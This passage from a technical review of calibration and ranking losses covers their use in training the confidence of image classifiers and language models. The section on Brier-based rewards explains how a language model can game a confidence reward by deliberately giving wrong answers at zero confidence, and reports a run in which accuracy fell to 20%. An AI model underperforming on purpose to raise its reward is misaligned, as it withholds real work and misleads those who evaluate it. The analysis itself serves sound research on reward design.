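| 0.90 and 0.60 | 0 | 0.0225 | 0.165 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| 0.75 and 0.75 | 0 | 0 | 0.188 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| 0.99 and 0.95 | 0.0653 | 0.0225 | 0.230 | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| 0.60 and 0.90 | 0.0900 | 0.0225 | 0.255 | 0.77 | 0.30 |

The true likelihoods score best on both rules, as they do in expectation on any strictly proper rule, but such rules can rank imperfect models differently. The overconfident model in the third row scores better than the reversed one on the Brier score but worse on log loss, which penalises confident mistakes more heavily.

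*Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) suggests that a useful forecast should have more resolution than calibration error. The overconfident model fails this test even though its ranking is perfect, and a constant forecast of 0.75 would have a better Brier score, but no resolution. Calibration methods can also remove some of a network's resolution. The harm to error detection that Zhu and colleagues found on small images also appeared on ImageNet.

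Resolution is closely related to ranking quality, but the two can differ. The reversed model has as much resolution as the first one, although its AUROC is only 0.30. This is because, as Berta and colleagues prove in general, the loss left after removing calibration error is the lowest loss obtainable by relabelling the confidences with any function, including one that reverses their order. The decomposition in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* instead relabels them with isotonic regression, which can't reverse the order. For the reversed model, it would give zero discrimination and a calibration error of 0.0675.

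*Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) extends the three-part decomposition to every strictly proper score. For the log loss, KL divergences replace the squared differences.

### Four predictions under each loss

The four predictions used earlier had correctness likelihoods of 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2. The next table adds the expected Brier excess, the average of $(c-\eta)^2$. The Correctness Ranking Loss is an average over all six pairs.

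| Confidences | Pairs in the wrong order | Correctness Ranking Loss | Softmax-matching loss | Brier excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.70, 0.40, 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.70, 0.50, 0.20, 0.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.040 |
| 0.90, 0.70, 0.29, 0.31 | 1 | 0.073 | 0.005 | 0.006 |
| 1.00, 0.70, 0.30, 0.00 | 0 | 0 | 0.012 | 0.015 |
| 0.45, 0.35, 0.20, 0.10 | 0 | 0.200 | 0.018 | 0.094 |
| 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.96 | 0 | 0.383 | 0.065 | 0.247 |

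The last two columns are related because the average squared gap between confidence and likelihood equals the variance of the gap plus the square of its average. The softmax-matching loss is approximately the variance, so it omits the squared average. For the squeezed confidences in the last row, the variance is 0.067 and the squared average is 0.181. For the shifted confidences in the second row, the variance is zero, so the squared average accounts for the entire 0.040.

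A loss that depends only on order would rate the squeezed confidences as perfect and penalize only the misordered ones. Yet the Brier excess of the squeezed confidences is about 40 times that of the misordered ones. As with the diagnoses discussed earlier, the squeezing matters to a clinic that decides each case by expected cost, but not to a doctor who only needs to find the two least reliable predictions. The expected log loss is infinite on the two rows that contain a confidence of exactly 0 or 1.

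With unlimited data and a model flexible enough to give every input its own confidence, minimising either proper score gives the result in the first row. That result is calibrated and has the best possible ranking, so a ranking loss could not improve it.

### How a good score limits ranking mistakes

Real models stop short of that ideal, so it matters how much ranking quality a nearly optimal score guarantees. Agarwal (2012), in *Surrogate Regret Bounds for Bipartite Ranking via Strongly Proper Losses*, answers this for problems with two outcomes, which here are a right and a wrong prediction. Regret is the gap between a model's expected loss and the lowest achievable one. A loss is strongly proper if reporting $c$ instead of $\eta$ always costs at least

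$$\frac{\lambda}{2}(c-\eta)^2$$

for some positive number $\lambda$. The Brier score has $\lambda=2$ and the log loss has $\lambda=4$. If $R$ is the regret and $\bar a$ the accuracy, Agarwal's theorem is

$$\text{best AUROC}-\text{AUROC}\;\le\;\frac{1}{\bar a(1-\bar a)}\sqrt{\frac{2R}{\lambda}}$$

The proof starts from the fact that if the confidences put two inputs in the wrong order, their errors must add up to at least the gap between the true likelihoods. Averaging over pairs shows that the loss in AUROC is at most the average absolute error divided by $\bar a(1-\bar a)$. The average absolute error is at most the square root of the average squared error, and strong properness limits the average squared error to $2R/\lambda$.

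The bound is loose. For the misordered confidences in the table, it allows AUROC to be 0.31 below the best possible value, while the actual drop is 0.05. For the squeezed confidences, it allows a drop of 2, which is no limit because AUROC lies between 0 and 1, and the actual drop is zero. The bound also weakens as errors become rarer. At 95% accuracy, guaranteeing an AUROC within 0.01 of the best requires a Brier regret of at most about 0.0000002.

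Agarwal shows that the exponent of the regret improves from 1/2 towards 2/3 if few inputs have nearly equal likelihoods. Without such an assumption, a faster rate is unlikely. *Proper losses regret at least 1/2-order* (2024) studies how regret bounds the distance between forecasts and true probabilities in general, and shows that the bound is at best of order 1/2 in the regret.

The theorem holds in only one direction, since a model can rank examples perfectly and still have a poor Brier score. Agarwal notes that ordinary logistic regression often ranks well without comparing examples, and leaves open for which kinds of data a pairwise version would learn faster.

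### Reasons to add a ranking term

Networks overfit the log loss. Once a network separates its training classes, it can reduce the loss further by raising its confidence, which makes it overconfident on new data. Berta and colleagues show that the problem also occurs in logistic regression, which they analyse for two classes with normally distributed features. The ranking depends only on the direction of the weight vector, while calibration also depends on its length, and training doesn't ensure that the length is right. The best calibration and the best separation of the classes require different amounts of regularisation.

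In that model, temperature scaling removes all the calibration error, so this kind of overfitting does not justify a ranking loss. Overfitting would justify one only if it also made the ranking of examples by confidence worse, as it did late in training in Moon and colleagues' experiments. Even then, stopping at a better epoch may be enough. On 196 tabular datasets, Berta and colleagues found that choosing the epoch by the loss after temperature scaling often gave better accuracy and class separation than choosing it by the ordinary log loss, although the results were noisy on small datasets.

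A ranking term may also make the log loss easier to minimise. *Understanding the Ranking Loss for Recommendation with Sparse User Feedback* (2024) studies click prediction for advertisements, where nearly all examples are negative. The gradient of the log loss on a negative example's logit equals the predicted click probability, so a prediction of 1% gives a gradient of only 0.01. When a positive and a negative example have equal logits, a pairwise logistic loss gives each a gradient of magnitude 0.5. The paper argues that these larger gradients on negatives explain part of the success that other researchers had attributed to better ranking. An accurate classifier has the reverse problem, since it makes many right predictions and few wrong ones.

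Limited flexibility gives a further reason. Suppose an uncertainty head can only output a straight-line function of one feature, and four equally common inputs have these values:

| Feature | 0 | 1 | 2 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness likelihood | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| Confidence with the best Brier score | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.60 |

The best line slopes downwards because the input at 10 influences it so strongly. This line orders only two of the six pairs correctly, whereas any rising line orders four. A user who needs only the order would be better off with a ranking loss, even with unlimited data.

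Few experiments test these reasons while holding everything else fixed. Moon and colleagues, and later Zhu and colleagues, trained the same networks with and without a ranking term and showed that adding one to cross-entropy can help. But the ranking term also added information through its target, the share of training epochs in which the network classified an example correctly. A squared-error term could use the same target. The comparisons described earlier don't include one, so they don't show how much of the benefit comes from comparing predictions and how much from the target.

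### Reweighting the loss by confidence

Another family of methods keeps an ordinary loss for each example but weights the examples differently. Focal loss multiplies cross-entropy by $(1-p_y)^\gamma$, where $p_y$ is the probability the model assigns to the recorded label, so it gives more weight to hard examples. Inverse focal loss multiplies it by $(1+p_y)^\gamma$, which gives more weight to easy ones. Researchers have credited both with improving calibration. AURC belongs to the same family, with the weights $-\ln(1-G)$ given earlier.

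*Revisiting Reweighted Risk for Calibration* (Zhou, Gruber and colleagues, 2026) connects these losses to selective classification through a result by Ma and Blaschko. If a score perfectly separates a model's right predictions from its wrong ones, then raising confidence to 1 on the right ones and lowering it to $1/K$ on the wrong ones does not increase the ECE. Here $K$ is the number of classes, and lowering confidence to $1/K$ amounts to abstaining.

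This links ranking to calibration, but only when the AUROC is 1. When outcomes are partly random, even the true likelihoods can't achieve that, and pushing confidences to the extremes would make calibration worse.

The loss that Zhou and colleagues propose caps the weights in AURC. If $G$ is again the share of examples with confidence no higher than a given example's, and $G_\tau$ is the share below a chosen cut-off, the weight is

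$$-\frac{\ln(1-\min(G,G_\tau))}{G_\tau}$$

With the cut-off at the median, an example at the 10th percentile has a weight of 0.21, and every example at or above the median has a weight of 1.39. The least confident examples therefore still count least, although the paper describes this weighting as a focus on the low-confidence region. The main change from AURC is that the most confident examples no longer dominate. The method estimates $G$ from a smoothed histogram of the batch so that $G$ is differentiable.

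On CIFAR-100, the loss cut the ECE of a ResNet50 from 7.2% with cross-entropy to 2.4%, at about the same accuracy. On CIFAR-10, it cut ECE from 3.0% to 1.7%, but accuracy fell from 94.5% to 92.5%. Temperature scaling removed much of the advantage on CIFAR-100. Averaged over four networks, the calibration error across all classes was 20% lower than with cross-entropy before scaling and 6% lower after it. On CIFAR-10, it was 22% lower before scaling and 26% lower after. The evaluation covers calibration and accuracy but not AUROC or AURC, so it doesn't show whether a loss derived from selective classification improved the ranking.

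Weights that depend on the model's own probabilities can also make a loss improper. With two classes, $\gamma=3$ and a true probability of 0.9, the expected focal loss is lowest at a confidence of about 0.65, and the expected inverse focal loss at about 0.99. Consistent with this, the fitted temperatures were 0.7 to 0.9 after focal loss (underconfident networks) and 1.1 to 1.4 after inverse focal loss (overconfident networks). The paper's text swaps "underconfident" and "overconfident" when describing these results.

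### Separating the classes before calibrating

Hebbalaguppe and colleagues train for both aims in sequence, in a method called RefCal. Its refinement loss works on the features $v_i$ that the network computes for each image:

$$\mathcal L_{ref}=\sum_i\left(\min_{p}\tfrac12\|v_i-v_p\|^2-\min_{n}\tfrac12\|v_i-v_n\|^2\right)$$

Here $p$ runs over images of the same class and $n$ over images of other classes. The loss is low when each image is close to a neighbour of its own class and far from all images of other classes. They instead minimise the existing supervised contrastive loss, which they prove is always larger than this one. After 1,000 epochs they freeze the features and train a linear classifier with a calibration loss for 100 more.

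The method separates classes, which is not quite the same as separating correct predictions from incorrect ones. Compared with cross-entropy alone, it raised accuracy from 47.6% to 58.5% and cut ECE from 21.7% to 13.8% on the unbalanced version of CIFAR-100. The improvements were smaller on the balanced version, where accuracy rose from 73.9% to 76.1% and ECE fell from 5.95% to 5.20%. Because the features, training length and accuracy all changed, these results can't isolate the effect of better refinement.

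The comparisons with temperature scaling are even less reliable. In the tables, scaling raises the ECE of the cross-entropy network from 5.95% to 8.00% on CIFAR-100 and from 7.3% to 27.0% on Tiny-ImageNet, which suggests a badly fitted temperature. On the unbalanced data, accuracy also falls by two points, although temperature scaling can't change the predicted class.

Hebbalaguppe and colleagues point out that a better model can improve both calibration and refinement. A common misreading of Murphy's formula is that the two must trade off against each other, which is true only if the total score stays fixed.

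### One output for probabilities and one for ranking

Fu and colleagues pursue both aims by giving SegWithU, their uncertainty head for medical scans, two outputs per voxel. The calibration output $U_{cal}$ is positive, and the frozen network's logits are divided by $\sqrt{1+U_{cal}}$. This divisor acts as a separate temperature for each voxel and is always above 1, so it can lower confidence but not raise it. They train $U_{cal}$ with the log loss of the resulting class probabilities.

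The ranking output can be any number, and three losses on right-or-wrong labels train it. The pairwise one compares a wrong voxel $i$ with a right voxel $j$:

$$\ln\left(1+e^{(u_j-u_i+\delta)/\tau}\right)$$

This is a smooth version of a margin loss, with margin $\delta$ and temperature $\tau$. Before the comparison, the method standardises the scores $u$ to zero mean and unit standard deviation, so their level and scale do not matter. A second loss compares each standardised score with its error label. The third applies a softmax that gives most weight to the voxels with the lowest uncertainty, and sums the weight that falls on errors.

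Because the segmentation network is frozen, its predictions stay the same in every version of the head. This makes the ablation study on heart scans an unusually clean test:

| Version | Brier score | AUROC | AURC × 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both outputs | 0.0113 | 0.984 | 2.5 |
| Calibration only | 0.0114 | 0.708 | 28.1 |
| Ranking only | 0.0122 | 0.982 | 3.0 |

Training for ranking alone gives nearly the full ranking quality but does not improve the Brier score. Training for calibration alone gives an AUROC of 0.708, but this exaggerates how poor the ranking is, since the entropy of the same network's probabilities has an AUROC of 0.971 with ordinary temperature scaling. The figure is probably low because voxels were ranked by $U_{cal}$ itself, which measures how much to lower the confidence, not how likely the prediction is to be wrong. For example, a voxel with a well-calibrated confidence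 of 0.5 needs no correction, but its prediction is wrong half the time.

Pursuing each aim also helped with the other. The ranking output uses $U_{cal}$ as one of its inputs, and removing the log loss worsened AURC from 2.5 to 4.4. Removing the pairwise loss, as noted earlier, was far more harmful.

SegWithU had better AUROC and AURC than the other methods on all three datasets, but it did not have the best Brier score on any of them. On heart scans, an ensemble of five networks had a Brier score of 0.0107, compared with 0.0113 for SegWithU. On liver scans, an earlier method called DUE had a score of 0.0057, compared with 0.0067 for SegWithU. Both the ensemble and DUE also outlined the organs slightly more accurately, which accounts for some of the difference in Brier score. The liver test set has only ten scans.

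The ablation removes the ranking losses one at a time but never replaces them all with a Brier score or log loss on the same error labels. Doing so would directly test whether comparing voxels with one another adds anything to a proper score.

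## Ranking terms in the confidence training of language models

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time instead of choosing from a fixed set of classes, so training its confidence requires new ways to judge whether an answer is correct and to measure how sure the model is. Few experiments isolate the effect of a ranking term in language models, and their results are mixed.

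### Correctness and confidence for generated text

An answer can be right without matching the reference word for word, so researchers measure how much its wording overlaps with the reference or ask another language model to judge it. Overlap scores run from 0 to 1, but AUROC and ECE need each answer to be marked right or wrong, so researchers have to choose a cut-off. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty in Language Models*, show that this choice can change which uncertainty measure looks best. They compared several measures for GPT-3.5 on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. The negative log-likelihood of the answer had the worst AUROC with a cut-off below 0.2 and the best with a cut-off above 0.8.

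Sampling gives a finer correctness target. If a model answers a question correctly in seven of ten attempts, the target is 0.7. The ten answers are independent draws given the question, unlike results from successive training epochs, but the target's standard error is still 0.14. *CALIBER* (2026) points out that this fraction suits confidence stated before the model answers. Confidence in a particular answer should be compared with whether that answer is right, since otherwise the three wrong answers would also get a target of 0.7.

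Confidence can come from the token probabilities, from a percentage that the model states, or from a small added network. Token probabilities depend on wording, so a right answer with many possible phrasings can have a low probability. Stated percentages are sensitive to the prompt, and *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes that they depend on both the model's information about its uncertainty and its ability to express it. An added network needs access to the model's internals but can work well. In *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026), such a network had an AUROC of 0.88, compared with 0.72 for a language model acting as judge.

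### Rank-calibration

Many uncertainty scores for text have no natural range. Semantic entropy, which measures how much a model's sampled answers differ in meaning, can exceed 100 in Huang and colleagues' experiments, while other scores stay between 0 and 1. Expected calibration error (ECE) doesn't work for a score like semantic entropy because an entropy of 100 can't be compared with an accuracy. Huang and colleagues instead test whether higher uncertainty means lower average answer quality, a property they call rank-calibration.

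Let $r(u)$ be the average quality of answers with uncertainty $u$. The rank-calibration error is

$$\text{RCE}=\mathbb{E}_U\Bigl|\,P\bigl(r(U')\ge r(U)\bigr)-P(U'\le U)\Bigr|$$

where $U$ and $U'$ are the uncertainties of two independently drawn answers. If an answer is among the 10% least uncertain, its expected quality should be in the top 10%.

To compute the error, Huang and colleagues sort the answers into equally large bins by uncertainty, then compare each bin's rank by uncertainty with its rank by quality. Suppose five bins, from least to most uncertain, have average qualities of 0.9, 0.7, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2. The second and third bins are each one place out of order, which counts as 0.25 because there are four other bins. The error is therefore (0 + 0.25 + 0.25 + 0 + 0)/5 = 0.1. Multiplying every uncertainty by 1,000 would not change the error. Quality can be graded, so the test needs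 no cut-off between correct and incorrect answers.

For right-or-wrong answers, Huang and colleagues prove that a strictly decreasing function can turn a rank-calibrated uncertainty score into a calibrated confidence. Any strictly decreasing function of a calibrated confidence is also rank-calibrated. But rank-calibration doesn't measure how well a score separates good answers from bad ones. If accuracy falls steadily from 0.81 for the least uncertain answers to 0.80 for the most uncertain, RCE is 0 even though AUROC is barely above 0.5.

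No score was best everywhere. For Llama-2-chat, with quality measured by word overlap, the negative log-likelihood had an RCE of 0.053 on the SQuAD questions, compared with 0.210 for semantic entropy. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, semantic entropy had the lower RCE, at 0.069 compared with 0.211. Applying an increasing function to a score can't lower its RCE, so Huang and colleagues used histogram binning, which can reorder whole bins. This reduced the RCE of semantic entropy for GPT-3.5 on TriviaQA from 0.059 to 0.026.

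Rank-calibration is a test and not a training loss, because its error depends on exact ranks and so has no useful gradient.

### A ranking term in truth anchoring

The most direct evidence on ranking losses for language models comes from Srey, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*. Their method, truth anchoring, leaves the language model unchanged. It trains a small network to turn one uncertainty score into the probability that the answer is right. The network has three hidden layers of 32 units, and its loss is

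$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{BCE}+\phi\,\frac{1}{|\mathcal P|}\sum_{(i,j)\in\mathcal P}\ln\bigl(1+e^{-(z_i-z_j)}\bigr)$$

Here $\mathcal L_{BCE}$ is the strictly proper log loss for right and wrong answers. The set $\mathcal P$ contains every pair of a right answer $i$ and a wrong answer $j$, and $z$ is the network's output before it becomes a probability. The weight $\phi$ is normally 1.

Srey and colleagues tested ten uncertainty scores on five models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama, Ministral and Gemma families. The questions came from TriviaQA, SciQ (science) and PopQA (often obscure people and things). For Ministral-3-8B, truth anchoring lowered ECE by an average of 17, 27 and 22 percentage points on the three datasets and raised AUROC by 3, 5 and 3 points. The averages hide large differences, as these four cases show (all figures are percentages):

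| Score, model and dataset | AUROC before | AUROC after | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability, Ministral, PopQA | 87.4 | 87.4 | 47.6 | 31.1 |
| Semantic entropy, Ministral, TriviaQA | 55.4 | 74.7 | 47.6 | 9.9 |
| CoE-R, Gemma, PopQA | 18.5 | 81.5 | 44.4 | 6.0 |
| Stated confidence, Qwen, PopQA | 82.2 | 81.9 | 20.6 | 27.5 |

CoE-R measures how the model's internal features change from layer to layer.

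These results all include the ranking term. When Srey and colleagues varied its weight, the term sometimes helped, but the results were unstable, especially for ECE. They suggest that pushing pairs apart can distort the probabilities the model learns from the log loss, and that a single score may contain too little information for the ranking term to use.

The first explanation can't be a conflict between the aims of the two losses. Take two answers with correctness likelihoods $p$ and $q$. The first is right and the second wrong with probability $p(1-q)$, and the reverse happens with probability $q(1-p)$. The expected ranking loss is therefore lowest when

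$$z_1-z_2=\ln\frac{p(1-q)}{q(1-p)}=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}-\ln\frac{q}{1-q}$$

This is the same difference in log-odds that the log loss trains. With enough data and a flexible enough network, the same scores minimize both losses, which is not true of the softmax and logistic losses in search. Any distortion here must therefore come from limited data or the way the network is trained.

The second explanation fits the results better. If the network learns an increasing function of the score, it can't change the order of the answers, whatever the loss. AUROC stayed the same to two decimal places in 37 of the 150 combinations of score, model and dataset. Some of the largest gains came from scores that tended to rank wrong answers above correct ones. Reversing the CoE-R ranking for Gemma on PopQA would raise AUROC from 18.5% to 81.5%, exactly the published gain, and the network could learn that reversal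 from the log loss alone. CUE, a rival method that also takes the text as input, raised AUROC for Ministral by an average of 7.3 points, compared with 3.8 for truth anchoring. It lowered ECE by less, 14 points compared with 22.

The unstable ECE more likely comes from the rule for when to stop training. Srey and colleagues base it on validation AUROC, which does not measure calibration. If the network preserves the score's order from the start, AUROC never improves, so training may stop before the probabilities have settled. In the 37 combinations with unchanged AUROC, ECE after truth anchoring averages 14.4%, compared with 5.4% in the other 113. Stopping by validation log loss instead, with and without the ranking term, would test this explanation.

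Measuring only ECE would also have missed a serious failure. When the researchers corrupted half of the SciQ training labels, ECE still improved by 22 points on average, but AUROC worsened by 15. A network can produce this result by giving nearly every answer the same probability.

### Training stated confidence with the Brier score

Most work on stated confidence uses a proper score without a ranking term. The usual method is reinforcement learning, in which the model generates responses and training makes those with higher rewards more likely. A common algorithm, GRPO, samples several responses to each question and compares each reward with the group's average. Because GRPO compares rewards rather than confidences, a Brier reward under GRPO is still not a ranking loss.

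Damani and colleagues proposed the best-known reward of this kind in 2025. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) gives it as

$$R=z-(c-z)^2$$

where $z$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $c$ is the stated confidence. The paper points out that training learns only from the confidences the model actually tries. A model that nearly always states 95% gets little information about whether 40% would be better.

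The first $z$ is essential. With the Brier score alone, a model can get the maximum reward by giving an obviously wrong answer and stating a confidence of 0. With Damani and colleagues' reward, an answer with correctness likelihood $\eta$ and honest confidence has an expected reward of $\eta-\eta(1-\eta)=\eta^2$, so a better answer always pays more. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) shows what happens with other combinations. It trained Qwen 2.5 3B on a modified version of HotpotQA, a question-answering dataset. The names of the runs imply the weights in this table:

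| Reward | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 0.506 | 36.5% |
| Correctness minus Brier score | 63.2% | 0.636 | 4.2% |
| Correctness minus twice the Brier score | 53.0% | 0.772 | 1.6% |
| Correctness minus log loss | 20.2% | 0.939 | 2.7% |
| Negative Brier score only | 0.0% | none | 0.5% |

The fourth row has excellent AUROC and ECE, but the model is wrong four times out of five. With that reward, a deliberately wrong answer at zero confidence has a higher expected reward than an honest attempt whose likelihood of being correct is below about 0.65. With twice the Brier score as the penalty, the threshold is 0.5. Deliberate mistakes are easy to rank below real attempts, so AUROC rises as accuracy falls. A ranking reward could create the same incentive if the model can change its answers.

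*Rewarding Doubt* (2025) avoids the problem by generating the answer first and rewarding only the confidence, and accuracy stayed stable in all its experiments. Jenane, Walha and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*, also fix the answers first. They sample several answers to each question and compute an entropy that is high when the answers differ in meaning. Platt scaling on held-out labels turns this entropy into a probability of being wrong, $u_{cal}$. The model then states an uncertainty $u$ and gets the reward

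$$1-\max(0.05,\;|u-u_{cal}|)$$

Because each question has a fixed target, the model does best under an absolute difference by stating a confidence within 0.05 of that target. An absolute difference would be improper with right-or-wrong labels.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B on TriviaQA and Natural Questions, then also tested it on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that it had not trained on. The table gives percentages:

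| Method | ECE, trained domains | AUROC, trained domains | ECE, GSM8K | AUROC, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training, reasoning before confidence | 34.2 | 66.2 | 22.3 | 62.2 |
| Brier reward | 15.7 | 83.4 | 33.3 | 66.9 |
| Entropy-based reward | 7.2 | 81.5 | 3.2 | 66.7 |

The entropy-based reward gave much better calibration, but the Brier reward ranked answers slightly better in both settings. Only the entropy-based method includes rescaling, because it uses Platt-scaled targets. Rescaling the Brier-trained confidences on held-out data might remove much of the difference in ECE on the trained domains. Part of the calibration error may also come from the training algorithm, GRPO. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) shows that, under both log and Brier rewards, GRPO gives biased estimates of how good each prediction is, and suggests that this bias leads to overconfidence.

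The choice of proper score matters in practice, even though all proper scores reward honesty. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained models to forecast real events with five proper scores. The Brier score gave the highest AUROC and the log score the lowest calibration error, although the differences in AUROC were fairly small. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, the probes for a 4-billion-parameter model had an AUROC of 0.81 with both the log loss and the Brier score, but ECE was 1.4% with the log loss and 2.7% with the Brier score. Neither loss compared examples with each other, so ordinary proper scores can produce both good calibration and useful ranking here.

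### Rewards that depend on order

*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) compared a ranking reward with proper scores for predicting, at each step, whether a language-model agent would complete a task, such as buying the right product in WebShop, a simulated online shop. The ranking reward is a smooth version of AUROC. It compares the confidence at a step with a running average of recent confidences from attempts with the opposite outcome, so it doesn't need a whole batch at once.

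| Reward for confidence | AUROC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Spherical score (proper) | 0.882 | 0.837–0.921 |
| Brier score (proper) | 0.864 | 0.822–0.903 |
| Ranking | 0.845 | 0.791–0.894 |
| Absolute difference (improper) | 0.839 | 0.788–0.887 |
| Log score (proper) | 0.828 | 0.770–0.880 |
| None | 0.559 | 0.479–0.636 |

The ranking reward did no better than the Brier score on the measure it was designed to improve. The intervals overlap, and they understate the uncertainty because all steps of one attempt share an outcome. A predictor that used only the step number and output length had an AUROC of 0.80, so some of the apparent skill may come from tracking how far an attempt has gone. The table does not report ECE, on which a ranking reward would be expected to do worse.

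The training algorithm made a larger difference than the form of the reward. With the ranking reward and a term that pulls confidence towards 0.5, GRPO gave AUROCs of 0.61 and 0.68 in two runs. RLOO, which compares each response with the average of the others in its group, gave 0.80 and 0.88.

Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, use a reward that ranks a whole batch. They generate several answers to each of several questions, pool them, and sort them by stated confidence. An answer with rank $r$ among $N$, counted from the least confident, has the weight

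$$\alpha_r=\sum_{j=1}^{r}\frac{1}{N-j+1}$$

The reward is $+\alpha_r$ if the answer is right and $-\alpha_r$ if it is wrong. With four answers, the weights from least to most confident are 0.25, 0.58, 1.08 and 2.08, so a mistake is penalized most when the model is most confident in it. Mistakes have the same weights in AURC, but AURC gives no credit for right answers. Luo and colleagues added the positive reward because the model would otherwise get no signal from a right answer, whatever its confidence in that answer.

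This reward still differs between answers when all the answers to a question are right, as long as their confidences differ. A reward for correctness alone would be the same for all of them, so the model would learn nothing from it. Luo and colleagues report substantially better trade-offs between error rate and the share of questions answered than with either a correctness reward or Damani and colleagues' reward, including on new kinds of task.

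The reward doesn't encourage honest probabilities, though. An answer with correctness likelihood $\eta$ has an expected reward of $(2\eta-1)\alpha_r$. The total for a batch is highest when the answers are ranked by likelihood, but each answer's own expected reward rises with its rank whenever $\eta$ exceeds 0.5. A model could therefore learn to state nearly 100% confidence for answers with likelihoods of both 0.55 and 0.95. The stronger incentive for the more likely answer may keep their stated confidences apart during training, but the two answers have the same optimum when considered individually.

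### Comparing answers to the same question

Choosing the best of four drafts from a language model requires ranking answers to the same question, while deciding which questions to pass to a person requires ranking answers to different questions. Srey and colleagues pair answers across questions. *Learning When Diffusion Language Models Should Regenerate* (2026) uses the same logistic loss but pairs only attempts at the same question, and adds a log loss to set the overall level of the scores. That log loss gives right and wrong attempts equal total weight, so a score of 0.5 indicates an average chance of being right, not a 50% chance. If 80% of attempts succeed, an attempt with an 80% chance of success should score 0.5.

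Pairwise training can also make calibration worse. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model to make a preferred response more likely relative to a rejected one, compared with a reference model. Parikh, Panchal and colleagues (2026) explain in *CATTO* that the loss does not constrain the absolute level of the probabilities, and models often become overconfident. They added a calibration term for every token, which lowered ECE by 2.2 to 7.6 percentage points on familiar data. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) instead uses DPO to improve confidence. Its preferred and rejected responses contain the same factual claims, but the preferred one has lower confidence in the wrong claims and higher confidence in the right ones. This teaches the model to correct its confidence in each claim, not to rank one question's answer against another's.

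Some systems compare questions without training on the comparisons. *Language Models Prefer What They Know* (2025) has a model choose which of two questions it is more confident about and combines many such choices into a ranking. The choices can contradict one another, so the method has to find the ranking that fits them best.

The clearest gain from a comparison term comes from medical image questions. Senoglu, Toschi and colleagues (2026), in *Just how sure are you?*, show a model each question in four versions, with the image present or blacked out and with the original or altered answer options. They sample ten answers to each version to estimate its accuracy $a$. For two versions $j$ and $k$ that differ in one respect, the alignment loss is

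$$\bigl[(c_j-c_k)-(a_j-a_k)\bigr]^2$$

where $c$ is the expected stated confidence. If blacking out the image lowers accuracy by 0.4, confidence should also fall by 0.4. The four pairs connect all four versions, so the loss is zero when confidence equals accuracy plus one constant for that question.

Two other terms set the level of confidence. One is the Brier score over all possible confidence tokens, which Senoglu and colleagues take from *ConfTuner* (2025). The other, called the anchor, penalises the squared distance of the confidence from 0.5 to prevent extreme values. On average over three medical datasets, the full method gave MedGemma-4B an AUROC of 0.693 and an ECE of 15.5%, compared with 0.599 and 31.1% for ConfTuner. On the hardest dataset, MedXpertQA, AUROC stayed near 0.5 for every method.

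Removing the alignment loss lowered MedGemma's AUROC by 20.5% on OmniMedVQA, the dataset it trained on, while ECE improved by 9.8%. The drop in AUROC is hard to attribute to comparing predictions, because the alignment loss may have helped mainly by spreading out confidences that the anchor pushed together. The Brier term had a weight of 0.2 in this run and the anchor 0.8, so without the alignment loss the best confidence for a question with accuracy $a$ is $0.2a+0.4$. All confidences should then lie between 0.4 and 0.6, and many will tie because the model states whole numbers on a short scale.

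The results for the second model fit this explanation. Qwen2-VL-7B was trained with a weight of 0.6 on the Brier term, which allows confidences from 0.2 to 0.8. Removing the alignment loss lowered its AUROC only from 0.884 to 0.835. An ablation that removed both the anchor and the alignment loss would show whether comparisons add anything beyond the Brier term.

### The softmax-matching loss remains untested

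Nobody appears to have published a test of the softmax-matching loss on a language model's confidence. LDDU takes text as one of its inputs, but it classifies emotions rather than generating answers. The alignment loss of Senoglu and colleagues is the most similar, since it also matches differences in confidence to differences in correctness and leaves an additive constant undetermined. However, it works within one question and uses squared differences instead of a softmax. The reward of Luo and colleagues ranks a whole batch but doesn't match the sizes of the differences.

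The loss would be reasonable to try on a language model. Sampling repeated answers to each question gives it a graded target between 0 and 1, which avoids the runaway errors that can dominate the softmax. The targets still vary as long as some questions are hard for the model. A batch of different questions could share one softmax, with a small Brier term to set the absolute level of confidence. As with the image classifiers, the essential control would be training with the Brier score alone on the same targets.
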